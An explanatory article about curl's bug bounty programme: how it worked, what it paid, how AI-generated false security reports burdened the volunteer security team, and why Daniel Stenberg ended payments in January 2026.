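# Why cash rewards attracted AI-generated reports to curl's bug bounty, and what ending them changed

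## What is curl, and how did its bug bounty work?

curl is a free, open-source tool for transferring data between computers, most often to or from a web server. From April 2019 to 31 January 2026 its developers ran a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw in the software. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded curl and still leads it, ended the payments because he thought they drew worthless reports, many of them AI-written.

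The project makes two products. The curl tool is a command that programmers type, or put in a script, to download a file or test a server. libcurl packages the same transfer code as a library that other programmers build into their applications. Most of curl's reach comes from libcurl, which runs in phones, cars, television sets, printers, home routers and game consoles. The developers' guide, on its page *Users of curl*, lists the YouTube app, Spotify, Instagram and Fortnite among the programs that use libcurl.

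Nobody knows how many copies of curl exist, and counting downloads doesn't help because many operating systems include curl and anyone may redistribute it without telling the developers. The developers guess from licence notices, "about" boxes and chance discoveries. Their guide gives a figure of more than twenty billion installations, and Stenberg estimated perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026).

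A mistake in software this common can expose a great many machines, and curl regularly connects to servers that its users do not control. In October 2026 the team fixed a flaw in how libcurl uploads data over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol that runs several transfers through one connection. The flaw was a "use-after-free", meaning that the program gave up a piece of memory but kept a pointer to it and later used that pointer. If an attacker can influence what has since been stored in that memory, they may be able to control what the program does. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called it "one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time". A malicious server could trigger it, and *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a demonstration, under strict conditions, in which the attacker's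 code ran on the victim's machine. In his weekly letter of 16 October 2026, Stenberg thought a real attack would need "a long series of bad luck", though the risk remains a concern because curl has billions of installations.

### Who does the work

Stenberg started in 1996 with about 100 lines of code. By August 2025, curl had 180,000 lines from 1,400 authors, and 20 to 25 developers were active in a typical month, according to a conference report by the Linux news site LWN that Pam (2025) reposted as *The challenge of maintaining curl*. A small, invitation-only security team handles security reports and makes the project's main decisions. In September 2025 it had seven members: Max Dymond, Stefan Eissing, Dan Fandrich, James Fuller, Daniel Gustafsson, Viktor Szakats and Stenberg. Gustafsson had stepped down by October 2026, which left six.

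Their main job with a report is triage, which means reading it, testing its claim and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. Membership of the seven-person team is unpaid, and Stenberg (2026), in *The 2026 curl team*, described it as "a lot of mostly thankless work without a paycheck". Stenberg himself, however, has been paid to work on curl full time since 2 February 2019, as he recounted in *Five year full time curl anniversary* (2024). His employer, wolfSSL, funds his salary by selling support contracts to companies that use curl in their products.

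It is less clear how many of the others are paid to work on curl. LWN counted one full-time employee in 2025, Stenberg. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that support customers allowed "some of us" to work on curl full time, but he did not say who. The Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund for open-source software, also paid for six months of work by Eissing and Stenberg on three specific improvements. Stenberg, who typically works 50 hours a week, loses paid development time when he handles a false report, while members who aren't paid for curl work use their own time.

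### Bugs, vulnerabilities and CVEs

A bug is any mistake that makes software misbehave, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm users. It is often hard to tell whether a bug is a vulnerability. In March 2022 a reporter showed that a malicious server could cut a connection in the middle of a message and leave libcurl reading from it forever, getting no data and keeping the processor busy. Stenberg agreed that this was "a terribly annoying bug" but not that it was a vulnerability. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue* (2022), he argued that any server can already stall a transfer indefinitely by sending nothing, so the flaw seriously affected only applications that had set no time limit on transfers. The reporter disagreed, and the team fixed the problem as an ordinary bug.

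The bounty paid only for vulnerabilities, so decisions like that one determined whether a reporter was paid. curl's vulnerability disclosure policy now lists many things that the team does not normally count as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, crashes that do no further harm, and flaws in unreleased code.

The team gives each vulnerability one of four severity levels. A LOW flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger, perhaps because it needs precise timing or a rarely used option. A MEDIUM flaw is easier to trigger but usually needs something else to go wrong before it does serious damage. A HIGH flaw is serious in itself and not hard to exploit. A CRITICAL flaw lets a remote attacker with no login easily take over an ordinary system without the user doing anything. Many organisations instead use a numerical scale called CVSS, which the curl team rejects as broken. Almost all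 curl vulnerabilities are LOW or MEDIUM. In September 2025 Stenberg counted two rated above MEDIUM among about eighty from roughly the previous five years.

Each confirmed vulnerability also gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue that lets software suppliers and users refer to the same flaw. The October 2026 upload flaw, for example, is CVE-2026-92392. The curl project is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can issue these numbers for its own software without asking anyone else.

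### The path of a valid report

During the bounty years, a reporter began by describing the suspected flaw on HackerOne, a commercial platform that hosts bug bounties. At first only the reporter and the security team could read the report. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, someone on the team replied within an hour on average. Several members then studied the code, asked questions and ran the reproducer (code or commands that trigger the flaw) if there was one. This could take hours or days. The team then closed most reports or, if they described an ordinary bug, moved them to the public bug tracker.

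For the small fraction of reports that survived, the team and the reporter worked out exactly what triggered the flaw and what harm it could do. They then had to agree on its severity, which Stenberg considered at least as hard as deciding whether the flaw was real. Reporters normally rated their finds several degrees higher than the team did, and sometimes the team overruled them. The team also drafted a first patch at this stage, partly to check that it understood the problem.

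If a flaw was rated LOW or MEDIUM, the developers put the fix into the public code straight away, without mentioning security, so that it had time for testing. They held back a fix for a HIGH or CRITICAL flaw until about 48 hours before the next release, because an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. They could not hold it back longer because curl's test systems run on public code. Releases normally came every eight weeks, so a fix waited at most 56 days. The team could release sooner if a flaw was bad enough, and it cut the cycle to six weeks for the upload flaw of October 2026.

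Meanwhile, the team reserved a CVE number and wrote an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw, the versions it affected and the exact code changes that introduced and fixed it. About a week before the release, they warned the makers of open-source operating systems through a restricted mailing list. On release day, they published the advisory and the fixed version of curl, and made the whole HackerOne discussion public. The reporter could claim the money only after this, and had twelve months to do so.

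### The bounty's history

For about twenty years curl had no bounty of its own. A researcher who found a flaw could apply to the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund on HackerOne that covered various internet software. Stenberg liked the idea but complained in *More curl bug bounty* (2018) that few people could tell the fund covered curl and that it paid for "only critical flaws".

In September 2018 the project joined Bountygraph, a new site where companies could sponsor rewards for a particular piece of software. curl's fund opened with 500 dollars. Within hours of the announcement, the file-storage company Dropbox added 32,768 dollars, and a week later Stenberg (2018), in *bug bounty reward amounts*, proposed rewards of up to 10,000 dollars. But by 26 November Bountygraph was closing because too few companies were willing to pay, and Stenberg (2018), in *to bounty or not to bounty*, told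 curl's developers that they were back where they had started.

The version of the bounty that lasted opened on HackerOne on 22 April 2019. Stenberg wrote in his launch post that curl was competing with other open and proprietary projects for researchers' attention. He argued that people with the right skills and tools would be more likely to look for flaws in curl, and to keep looking, if they could earn money by finding one. The money came mostly from donations. For the two higher levels, the maximum rewards on curl's first bounty page (2019) were well below what he had proposed the year before.

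| Severity | Proposed ceiling, September 2018 | Actual ceiling, April 2019 | Typical reward, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | $500 | $500 | about $500 |
| MEDIUM | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| HIGH | $5,000 | $1,500 | almost $5,000 |
| CRITICAL | $10,000 | $2,000 | no such flaw reported |

Early payouts fell short of even these ceilings. In its first twelve months, the programme paid 1,400 dollars for six vulnerabilities, an average of 233 each, according to Stenberg's *curl's bug bounty one year in* (2020). The money still attracted 112 reports. Stenberg estimated that the team quickly dismissed around 80% of them because they concerned things the bounty expressly excluded, such as the project's web hosting. A common complaint was that anyone could edit curl's wiki. Only about one report in nineteen was a vulnerability, long before AI-written reports became a problem for the project.

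In May 2019, Stenberg (2019) announced in *Possibly higher bug bounties* that Dropbox would support rewards of up to 32,000 dollars for HIGH or CRITICAL flaws that met some further conditions. But in mid-2020 the largest reward so far was 700 dollars. When Stenberg happily announced it, someone pointed out that Apple had just paid a researcher 100,000 dollars for a flaw in its own products. Stenberg wrote in *bug-bounty reward amounts in curl* that donations were by then coming in much faster than rewards were going out, and that the team had decided to raise the amounts.

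The larger change came in September 2021, when curl joined a relaunched Internet Bug Bounty, as Stenberg announced in *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (2021). By then the project had paid almost 17,000 dollars from its own donated funds. From then on, the pooled fund raised the money from companies, set the amounts and paid the reporters. Stenberg had been sceptical because of how earlier attempts had gone, and it mattered a good deal to him that the curl security team would remain the only judge of what counted as a vulnerability in curl. The team also continued to triage the reports. The arrangement made the bounty more generous at no financial cost to curl, and the fund gave the project a further 20% for each reward.

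### What the money bought

Stenberg published the fullest account, *curl bug-bounty stats*, in late 2024, about five and a half years into the programme. Of 477 reports, 73 (roughly 15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, 311 described neither, and the team was still assessing one. Three of the vulnerabilities were rated HIGH severity and none was rated CRITICAL. By September 2025, the programme had received almost 600 reports. Stenberg announced the end of the programme in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and reported final totals of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than 100,000 dollars in rewards.

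Up to late 2024, the programme had made 69 payments to only 27 people, averaging about 1,220 dollars each. Harry Sintonen had collected 25 of those payments, totalling 29,620 dollars, over a third of the money paid. Stenberg said the best bug finders knew the protocols and curl's code well and looked for places where the two did not match. Some had built their own fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks.

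In 2024 Stenberg called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success" and a key part of keeping users safe. In January 2026, as he was closing it, he still wrote that curl was better "as a direct result" and that he was proud of what the programme had done. Repairing 87 flaws surely made curl safer, but it is harder to say how many of them the money uncovered, because there is no record of what the same researchers would have reported for nothing. A few reporters of confirmed vulnerabilities declined the reward, and Stenberg had observed in 2022 that finding a flaw in curl was a "feather in the hat" for a security researcher, apart from the cash.

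## What were the AI-generated reports like, and what did they cost to check?

Stenberg first complained at length about AI-written security reports on 2 January 2024, in a blog post called *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) He came to call these reports AI slop, a term he uses only for reports that are invented, wrong or empty, not for accurate ones produced with AI's help. Slop had practically disappeared from curl by the spring of 2026, but in the two years before that it took up more and more of the security team's time.

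When the post appeared, slop was still rare. The bounty had always attracted what Stenberg called "luck seekers", people who searched the source code for suspicious patterns or ran a basic scanner, then submitted the output hoping for a few dollars. Of the 415 reports so far, 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar. Stenberg compared the other 66% to the most stupid kind of spam, and the team could usually spot them quickly.

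He was more worried about false reports that seemed to have a point, because the team needs longer to research and reject them. "Better crap is worse", he wrote, and he gave two examples.

In the autumn of 2023, the day before curl published a serious vulnerability, someone falsely reported that its fix had already leaked online, which would have given attackers a head start. The reporter had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the text mixed up details of older vulnerabilities whose fixes were rightly public. Because the reporter mentioned Bard, the team closed the report without much research.

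The other example was *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (2024), which a HackerOne user called hackers_ submitted on 28 December 2023 and curl made public five days later. It concerned curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections between a program and a server. After a friendly greeting, the reporter linked to a line that used strcpy, a C function that copies text to another place in memory without checking that it fits. Text that is too long overwrites adjacent memory. This is called a buffer overflow, and attackers can sometimes use one to run their own code.

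The reporter proposed a fix and listed three steps to reproduce the flaw: send a crafted request, supply a random value too long for the buffer, and observe that strcpy does not check the length. The second step was impossible because curl generates the random value itself, always at the same length. The code also checks that the value fits before copying it.

Stenberg thought the report looked better than the average first submission, and the user had a decent reputation score on HackerOne. He read the code, found no overflow, and read it twice more. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, he asked where the overflow would happen. A reader of his blog noticed that the answer began "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", although the reporter was writing to the triager. Stenberg asked again several times, got more invented details, and closed the report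 that afternoon. He couldn't be sure that an LLM had written the answers, but he saw several signs of it.

Many later reports also claimed that curl's use of strcpy was unsafe. The function has a bad reputation among C programmers, so a chatbot can easily produce a plausible warning about it, even where the surrounding code makes it safe. When curl's developers removed strcpy in December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *no strcpy either*, called it a "honey pot" for hallucinated vulnerability claims, but he expected reporters to make up other claims instead.

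### From an apology to a fake crash

On Sunday 8 December 2024, napol-webug (2024) claimed in *Buffer Overflow Risk in Curl_inet_ntop and inet_ntop4* that two curl functions for turning internet addresses into readable text did not properly check the size of their buffer. The reporter called curl "a software that I love" and apologised in case the report was off the mark. Stenberg thanked the reporter and asked about the claim. According to heise online's *To the point of burnout*, the answers then became inconsistent, as chatbots' answers often do when someone points out a mistake. The reporter complained when the team closed the report and marked it as spam. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 13 December 2024 that the report had taken up hours of his Sunday afternoon.

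According to the same letter, someone had submitted at least twelve AI-written reports that Friday to widely used projects on GitHub, where curl's developers keep their code. He had accidentally pasted his ChatGPT conversation into some of them. In it, he asked for the major bug in a piece of code, received a plausible but false answer, and then asked for a bug report that would "make it sound extremely major". GitHub removed him and everything he had submitted within four hours. curl ran its bounty through HackerOne, not GitHub, so the reward does not obviously explain what he did.

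The most elaborate fake was probably *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), which a user called evilginx submitted on 4 May. HTTP/3, the successor to HTTP/2, also carries several streams of data over one connection. evilginx claimed that a malicious server could make two streams depend on each other in a loop, corrupting memory in curl 8.13.0 and possibly letting an attacker run code. The report had numbered sections and looked like the work of a professional security tester. It included changes to a real Python library for HTTP/3, code for the malicious server, a script to start the attack, a rule for detecting it and advice on defending against it.

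For proof, evilginx relied on GDB, a debugger that lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect its memory. evilginx's instructions were to pause curl at a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame and watch it crash there. One of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, would then contain 4141414141414141. In the code that computers use for text, 41 stands for the letter A, and the malicious server filled its streams with that letter. A programmer who saw the number would conclude that data from the server had overwritten curl's memory.

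The whole report was false. Stenberg went through it under the heading "LIES" in the slides for his talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026). The function does not exist, the debugger session and register contents are made up, and the crash does not happen.

The report also contained smaller clues. The changes to the Python library identified versions of a file as 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, which look like placeholders. A comment in the server code gave the number of streams as 100, but the loop below it opened only 50. Under "Memory Corruption Evidence", evilginx gave commands for inspecting a crash and two conclusions, but no output from the commands. These clues are easy to see once you know the report is false, but a busy reader could miss them or take them for carelessness.

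Harry Sintonen, who had earned more from curl's bounty than anyone else, explained why a missing function was not enough to disprove the report. The invented function's name begins with ngtcp2, a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a checker would have to search that project's code too. If the team objected that a function did not exist, Sintonen wrote, the reporter would refer to an older or newer version of some component and give a version identifier that did not exist either. Nobody could reproduce the attack, because part of the set-up modified imaginary code. He thought an expert could find all these discrepancies, but only with time and effort.

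The team closed the report the same day. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, quoted Stenberg admitting he had "wasted far too much time" on it because he was still a little inexperienced with slop. That month Stenberg announced that reporters would have to declare any use of AI and that the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He wrote in the statement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, that curl was "effectively being DDoSed". A DDoS attack floods a server with so many requests that it can no longer function.

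He added that the team had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI's help. That changed in the autumn, when the researcher Joshua Rogers reported real mistakes to curl that he had found with a specialised AI tool, as Stenberg told Kate Holterhoff in *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*.

### Why the team couldn't dismiss slop at a glance

Stenberg learned to recognise AI-written text from experience. In his February 2026 slides, he listed the signs as excessive politeness, perfect English, titles with every word capitalised, emoji, too many bullet points and too much length. These signs could make the team suspicious, but they didn't show whether the vulnerability was real, so someone still had to check. Stenberg had pointed out in 2024 that people who aren't fluent in English may use AI to translate or phrase a genuine find, and he saw nothing wrong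 with that.

Detailed reports used to be more credible, because a reporter who supplied test code and debugger output had usually spent time on the problem. Stenberg told Holterhoff that this had given the system "a built-in sort of balance" between the reporter's work and the team's. Chatbots removed that balance because they can produce pages of technical detail in seconds. The team then had to read longer, more complicated reports that were less accurate.

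Disproving a reported flaw is also harder than confirming one. The team can confirm a buffer overflow with one input that triggers it, but to reject the claim they have to satisfy themselves that no input can, which may mean following the data through several functions. Guessing was too risky, because a real flaw could affect billions of installations.

The curl team could not ask outsiders to help check these reports, as it can with ordinary bugs, because a security report has to stay private until the team knows whether it is real.

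### The figures of July 2025

By the summer, Stenberg was publicly considering ending the rewards. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), published on 14 July, he estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop. Only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. curl was receiving about two reports a week on average, but eight had arrived in the week before the post.

Stenberg attached a list of 21 slop reports, and a later version, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 by 23 November 2025. The problem grew quickly. Six entries cover more than a year, up to and including 8 December 2024. The team added 15 over the next seven months and another 15 in the four months after that. These numbers may be too low, because Stenberg left out several reports he found highly suspicious.

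The confirmed rate, the share of reports that the team accepts as vulnerabilities, fell sharply in 2025. Measured over the whole programme, it was 15% in both January 2024 and late 2024. Between those two counts, the team received 62 reports and confirmed nine vulnerabilities, a rate of almost 15%. In his closing announcement on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that the decline began slowly in the second half of 2024 and "accelerated badly in 2025", when the rate dropped below 5%. Brockmeier reported that at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, Stenberg put the rate at one report in 20 or 30, compared with one in six in the past.

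The July figure rests on only about three vulnerabilities, which is 5% of the roughly 56 reports that would arrive from January to mid-July at two a week. Chance is unlikely to explain so low a number. At the old rate of 15%, the team would have expected about eight, and would have found three or fewer in only about one in forty such periods.

If 20% of reports were AI slop, as Stenberg estimated in July, slop can't explain the whole fall either. Had the other reports been as good as before, the overall confirmed rate would have been 12%. For it to drop to 5%, the confirmed rate among those other reports must have fallen to about 6%. Slop could account for the fall by itself only if it made up about two thirds of all reports. By February 2026, Stenberg put slop at 30–70% of submissions in his slides, but warned that the exact share was hard to assess.

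Reports that were not plainly AI-made got worse too. Stenberg called these "human slop" and wrote that they differed from the plainly AI-made ones only in that the team couldn't immediately tell an AI had made them, though it often suspected so. In January 2026 he presumed AI had misled these reporters as well and they had hidden it better. He also thought researchers might have found most of the easy vulnerabilities in the bounty's first five years, which would lower the confirmed rate even if reporters were as careful as ever. There is no good way to tell how much each cause contributed.

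Some bad reports surely didn't involve AI. In his slides, Stenberg cited people who reported finding curl's code repository, which is public because curl is open source. Others complained that curl could read files on the user's own computer through addresses beginning with "file://", which are designed for that purpose.

### How many hours did a vulnerability cost?

Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of the security team, who each spent perhaps 30 minutes on it, and sometimes as much as three hours. That puts the total per report between about 1.5 person-hours (three people for half an hour each) and 12 (four people for three hours each).

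To find one vulnerability at a confirmed rate of 15%, the team had to check between six and seven reports on average. At 5% it had to check twenty. Multiplying by the time per report gives the cost of triage for each confirmed vulnerability:

| Confirmed rate | Reports checked per vulnerability | Person-hours if each report takes 1.5 | Person-hours if each report takes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 10 | 80 |
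| 5% | 20 | 30 | 240 |

The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of this wide range. Reaching 240 hours would require four people to spend three hours each on every report, and the team closed many reports much faster. Stenberg told Holterhoff that a typical slop report meant "a couple of hours of work". At two person-hours per report, the team would spend about 13 hours for each vulnerability at the old rate and 40 at the new one. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, spoke of two to eight unbudgeted hours for a maintainer, which is at least the same order of magnitude as Stenberg's estimate.

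If the time to check each report stayed the same, the fall from 15% to 5% in the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities tripled the checking time for each vulnerability found. If slop also took longer to check than earlier invalid reports, as Stenberg believed, that time rose further. Some of it was still useful, because some reports that failed as vulnerabilities led the developers to fix ordinary bugs. The table leaves out the work after the team confirms a vulnerability, such as writing the fix and the advisory.

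The share of reports that were confirmed was about as low in the bounty's first year as in 2025, but the team could dismiss most of the first-year reports quickly. The false reports in 2025 were much more work because many of them claimed specific flaws in curl's code, and someone had to read that code to refute them.

The weekly load also depended on how many reports came in. At the rate of two a week that Stenberg gave in July, triage took 3 to 24 person-hours a week. The average for 2025 was higher. Stenberg wrote in 2026 that curl was getting more than one report a day, double the previous year's rate, which implies three to four a week in 2025. Triage at that rate would take 4.5 to 48 person-hours a week, or 6 to 8 if each report took two person-hours. In the week when eight reports arrived, the range was 12 to 96 person-hours.

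### What the work displaced

Six or eight hours a week was a lot for this team of seven, because only Stenberg worked on curl full time. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that the others "might only have three hours per week for curl". If each report occupied three or four of the seven, an average member helped with about half of them. In the week with eight reports, that meant four reports and at least two hours of work, at half an hour or more each. A member with three hours for curl would have had at most one left, and a single report that took three hours would have used up the whole week's time.

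Stenberg could spare three wasted hours more easily, but checking reports still delayed other work. He explained in 2024 that a possible vulnerability takes priority over almost everything else in the project, so a developer may have to stop fixing "a really annoying bug" to look at one. If the report is false, curl is no more secure, and the developer has lost time that could have gone to fixing the bug or building a new feature.

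Stenberg complained about the mental strain at least as much as about the hours. In July 2025 he wrote of the "emotional toll" of dealing with "mind-numbing stupidities". In January 2026 he wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the endless slop took "a serious mental toll" and was "hampering our will to live". His February slides listed effects on the team's sleep, life and mental health. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for a talk that October, he recalled the burnout that came from saying "This isn't real" many times a day.

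These descriptions come from Stenberg alone, and he tends to use strong language. The strain could also affect curl's users. In his February slides, he warned that the number of reports might lead the team to reject a real one and might hurt the quality of curl itself.

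## What reasons did Stenberg give for ending the payments?

Stenberg ended the payments to remove the incentive to send bad reports, which he hoped would save the security team time. He believed that the best researchers would keep reporting real vulnerabilities without a reward. Closing the bounty did not save curl money, because the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards.

### From a suggestion to a decision

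The idea of ending the payments came up on curl's mailing list on 14 July 2025, the day Stenberg published *Death by a thousand slops*. Patrick Monnerat suggested leaving HackerOne because it advertised the bounty too much. Stenberg (2025), in *Re: rethink the bug-bounty?*, replied that the bounty had possibly served its purpose and that dropping it would remove the incentive for the "sloppers". But the team had briefly discussed it that day and more or less agreed to wait a few months.

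By 12 August, Stenberg saw no improvement, only "a rather intense flood of rubbish". *A future off HackerOne?* (Stenberg, 2025) proposed taking one step at a time and stopping as soon as something worked. curl would first leave HackerOne but keep paying, if the Internet Bug Bounty had no objection. Reports would go through GitHub's private reporting feature, where he hoped bans would work a little better. If that didn't help enough, curl would stop paying, at least temporarily. After that, it might demand a contract or a deposit before accepting a report. He already expected to reach this last step, because he suspected that ending the payments "won't change things much".

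curl was still on HackerOne and still paying when 2026 began, and reports were now arriving much faster. In Stenberg's weekly letter of 16 January 2026, he described seven that had come in within sixteen hours at the start of that week. Some of them identified real bugs and took the team "a good while" to deal with, but none was a vulnerability. He counted twenty reports so far that year. That is almost nine a week, compared with about two a week the previous July.

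AMR (2026), a bug hunter writing on the blog of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, later said that all twenty had failed, but Stenberg had written this only about the seven. Seven failures in a row were not unusual by then. If one report in twenty describes a real vulnerability, a batch of seven will contain none about 70% of the time, and even at the old confirmed rate of 15%, about a third of the time. The batch is therefore weak evidence of whether reports were still getting worse, but it does show how much work could reach the team in less than a day.

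On 14 January, Stenberg opened pull request 20312 on GitHub, proposing to remove the bounty from curl's documentation. (A pull request, or PR, is a proposed change to a project's files that others can discuss before it is merged.) He told heise online, for its article *curl: Project ends bug bounty program*, that it was "just a PR still" and that the wording and timing might change, but that it was going to happen.

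Journalists reported on the pull request before it was merged. In his weekly letter of 23 January 2026, Stenberg wrote that it had set off "a whirlwind of attention". He wasn't used to reporters covering a decision before he had explained it, and he found it inefficient because people kept asking him questions that he was about to answer on his blog. He posted his explanation on daniel.haxx.se on Monday 26 January, with a list of eleven articles that others had already published. The bounty closed on Saturday 31 January.

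### What the notice said, and what Stenberg added

In the pull request notice, which Neowin reprinted in *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop reports*, the curl team announced that it would no longer pay for bugs or vulnerabilities. It also would not help researchers get rewards for curl problems from anyone else, which ruled out the Internet Bug Bounty too. The only reason the team gave was that it had "concluded the hard way" that the prospect of payment gave people too strong a temptation to find or invent problems in bad faith, and that the developers ended up overloaded and abused. The team ended by saying that curl still values valid reports.

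Neither the notice nor the shorter version that curl's developers shipped with release 8.19.0 mentions AI. The shorter version also omits the words about learning the hard way and presents the point about incentives as a general fact about bug bounties.

In his letter of 16 January, Stenberg said the main goal of ending the payments was to remove the incentive to send "crap and non-well researched reports", whether "AI generated or not". He confirmed to heise online that the decision had to do with AI slop. In Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*, he said that "AI slop and bad reports in general" had been increasing and that curl had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". He said the team was spending far too much time on findings that were "not real, exaggerated, or misunderstood", all of which people can also produce without AI.

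Headlines about AI slop often omitted that qualification. By then curl was benefiting considerably from AI. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week*, December 13, 2025, that the team had received six reports that week, of which two were clearly AI slop and one was a genuine vulnerability. That brought the number of vulnerabilities awaiting publication to three, all found with AI-powered tools. He also told Elektroniktidningen that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. A rule against AI would have excluded those reports without stopping people from submitting careless ones of their own.

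### Three trends

In the blog post, Stenberg blamed a combination of three trends. He had been complaining for months about two of them, AI slop and the falling quality of reports that showed no obvious sign of AI.

Stenberg had previously said less about the third trend, which he called a "bad faith attitude". He wrote on daniel.haxx.se that many reporters tried too hard to "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad". They went to great lengths to defend a finding but rarely wrote a fix or worked with the team to improve curl in the long run. He described this as a feeling and gave no count.

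This complaint fits the bounty's payment rules, which gave reporters more money for more severe vulnerabilities but nothing extra for fixing them. Reporters could therefore earn more by arguing about severity, but not by writing a patch. In his talk at the FOSDEM conference on 1 February, which Brockmeier reported, Stenberg said that the reward ran from 500 dollars for a LOW flaw to 10,000 for a CRITICAL one. He called the top sum, which no one ever collected, "the pipe dream" and said it was the reason "every report is labeled critical".

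### Why taking away the money might work

Stenberg wrote in the post that a reward brings in real reports but also makes it "too easy to be annoying with little to no penalty". If a chatbot's report is false, the sender risks only a ban and some reputation on an account that is easy to replace, while the security team has to do the work of checking it. If the report happens to be true, the sender may get hundreds or thousands of dollars. Without the reward, a bad report is just as easy to send, but the sender can no longer earn money from it. People who report flaws because they use curl or want the credit still have a reason to do so.

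Stenberg thought curl would remain secure without the payments, and that its security might "even improve" because the team would waste less effort. This assumes that the bad reporters came mainly for the money and the good ones did not, and he had limited evidence for either assumption.

Stenberg's account of the bad reporters varied. The notice refers to people who make things up in bad faith. But two days after proposing it, Stenberg described a long discussion with someone whose AI-written report he had publicly mocked, and said it had reminded him that such people are often just ordinary humans whom AI has misled. His FOSDEM slides on daniel.haxx.se listed three reasons people send slop: money, many reporters' belief that they have a real case, and the belief that AI can do this kind of work.

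Ending the payments could deter some honest but mistaken reporters as well as fraudsters, because a person can sincerely believe a chatbot's finding and still have asked the chatbot only because there was a reward. It would not deter someone who wants to help, trusts the chatbot and has never thought about the reward, and nobody knew how many of the bad reports came from people like that. Stenberg also had figures from HackerOne in which curl received more noise than other open-source projects that paid for reports. He suspected that money was "a big part of the explanation", but said the exact reason curl suffered more than others was still unknown.

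Stenberg wrote that he believed "the best and our most valued security reporters" would still tell curl about vulnerabilities without the payments. When he launched the bounty in 2019, he had argued that money would draw skilled people to curl. Both can be true if the reward encouraged people to look for vulnerabilities but mattered less to whether they reported what they found. In that case, ending the payments could still leave some vulnerabilities unreported because nobody looked for them.

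Ending the payments could have meant missing a meaningful number of vulnerabilities. Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in mid-July 2025, and the final total in late January was 87, so even in its worst period the bounty was bringing in about one a month. If all of those reports had depended on the money, curl would have missed roughly a dozen vulnerabilities a year in exchange for fewer hours of triage, a bad trade-off for software with billions of installations. Stenberg was betting that the number was closer to one or two a year, which would make the trade-off much better.

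### The four measures

The post announced four measures:

- curl would pay nothing for security reports, whatever their severity.
- It would stop recommending HackerOne as the place to send them.
- Reporters would use GitHub's private vulnerability reporting, or email the security team.
- The team would continue to ban anyone who submitted AI slop at once, and to ridicule them in public.

Only the first was directly about incentives. Stenberg had no complaint about HackerOne as a host, and thanked it for letting curl use the platform for free for years. He wanted to leave partly because he saw no need for a bounty platform without a bounty, and partly because a move would make the change more visible. For about a year, curl had been publishing every incoming report on HackerOne. He expected this to be harder on GitHub, but wanted to find a way to continue, even if it was imperfect.

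In August, Stenberg had planned to change the platform first and the rewards later, which would have shown the effect of each. Instead, curl changed both on the same day. If reports fell in February, it would be hard to tell whether people had lost interest without the cash or hadn't found where to report on GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

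Mocking the worst reports was an old practice, and Stenberg was a little uneasy about it. One person with whom he had a long discussion accused him of having "ruined their professional life". Stenberg thought this was exaggerated, since he knew only a hacker alias the person had once used in a report, and not their name, language or even continent. He accepted that he needed to show restraint and that the sender might be a teenager who had made a single mistake. He still thought mockery was one of the better ways to teach people never to report a flaw they don't understand and can't reproduce.

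### First reactions

Joshua Rogers, who had found real mistakes in curl with AI tools the previous autumn, supported ending the payments. He checks and adds to what the tools produce before he reports anything. "I personally would have pulled the plug long ago," he told the magazine Elektroniktidningen. He expected that few vulnerabilities would have gone unnoticed without the bounty. He said the real reward for finding a vulnerability in curl was fame, and that even 10,000 dollars was not much for someone able to find a critical one.

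Rogers (2025), who had run the browser company Opera's bounty for two years, had already argued in *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories* that bounties encourage low-quality reports from people for whom 500 dollars is months of pay, and who can send many guesses in the hope that one succeeds. A valid report is worth the same to curl wherever its sender lives, but the reward can be worth much more to someone in a poor country. Rogers also recalled a Bugcrowd employee who admitted that a report was completely wrong but still advised the company to pay, to encourage the reporter to try harder next time.

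This is plausible, but neither Rogers nor Stenberg had figures on where curl's bad reports came from. Rogers is also a poor test of whether good researchers need the money. He values a day of his time at nearly 1,000 dollars, and he had reported his finds in 2025 without expecting any reward. In the same post he called curl's bounty "by far the best to deal with" of those he had used that year, although his reward was publicity. If fame motivates researchers, as he says, it could also tempt them to exaggerate their findings, and curl had no way to remove that incentive.

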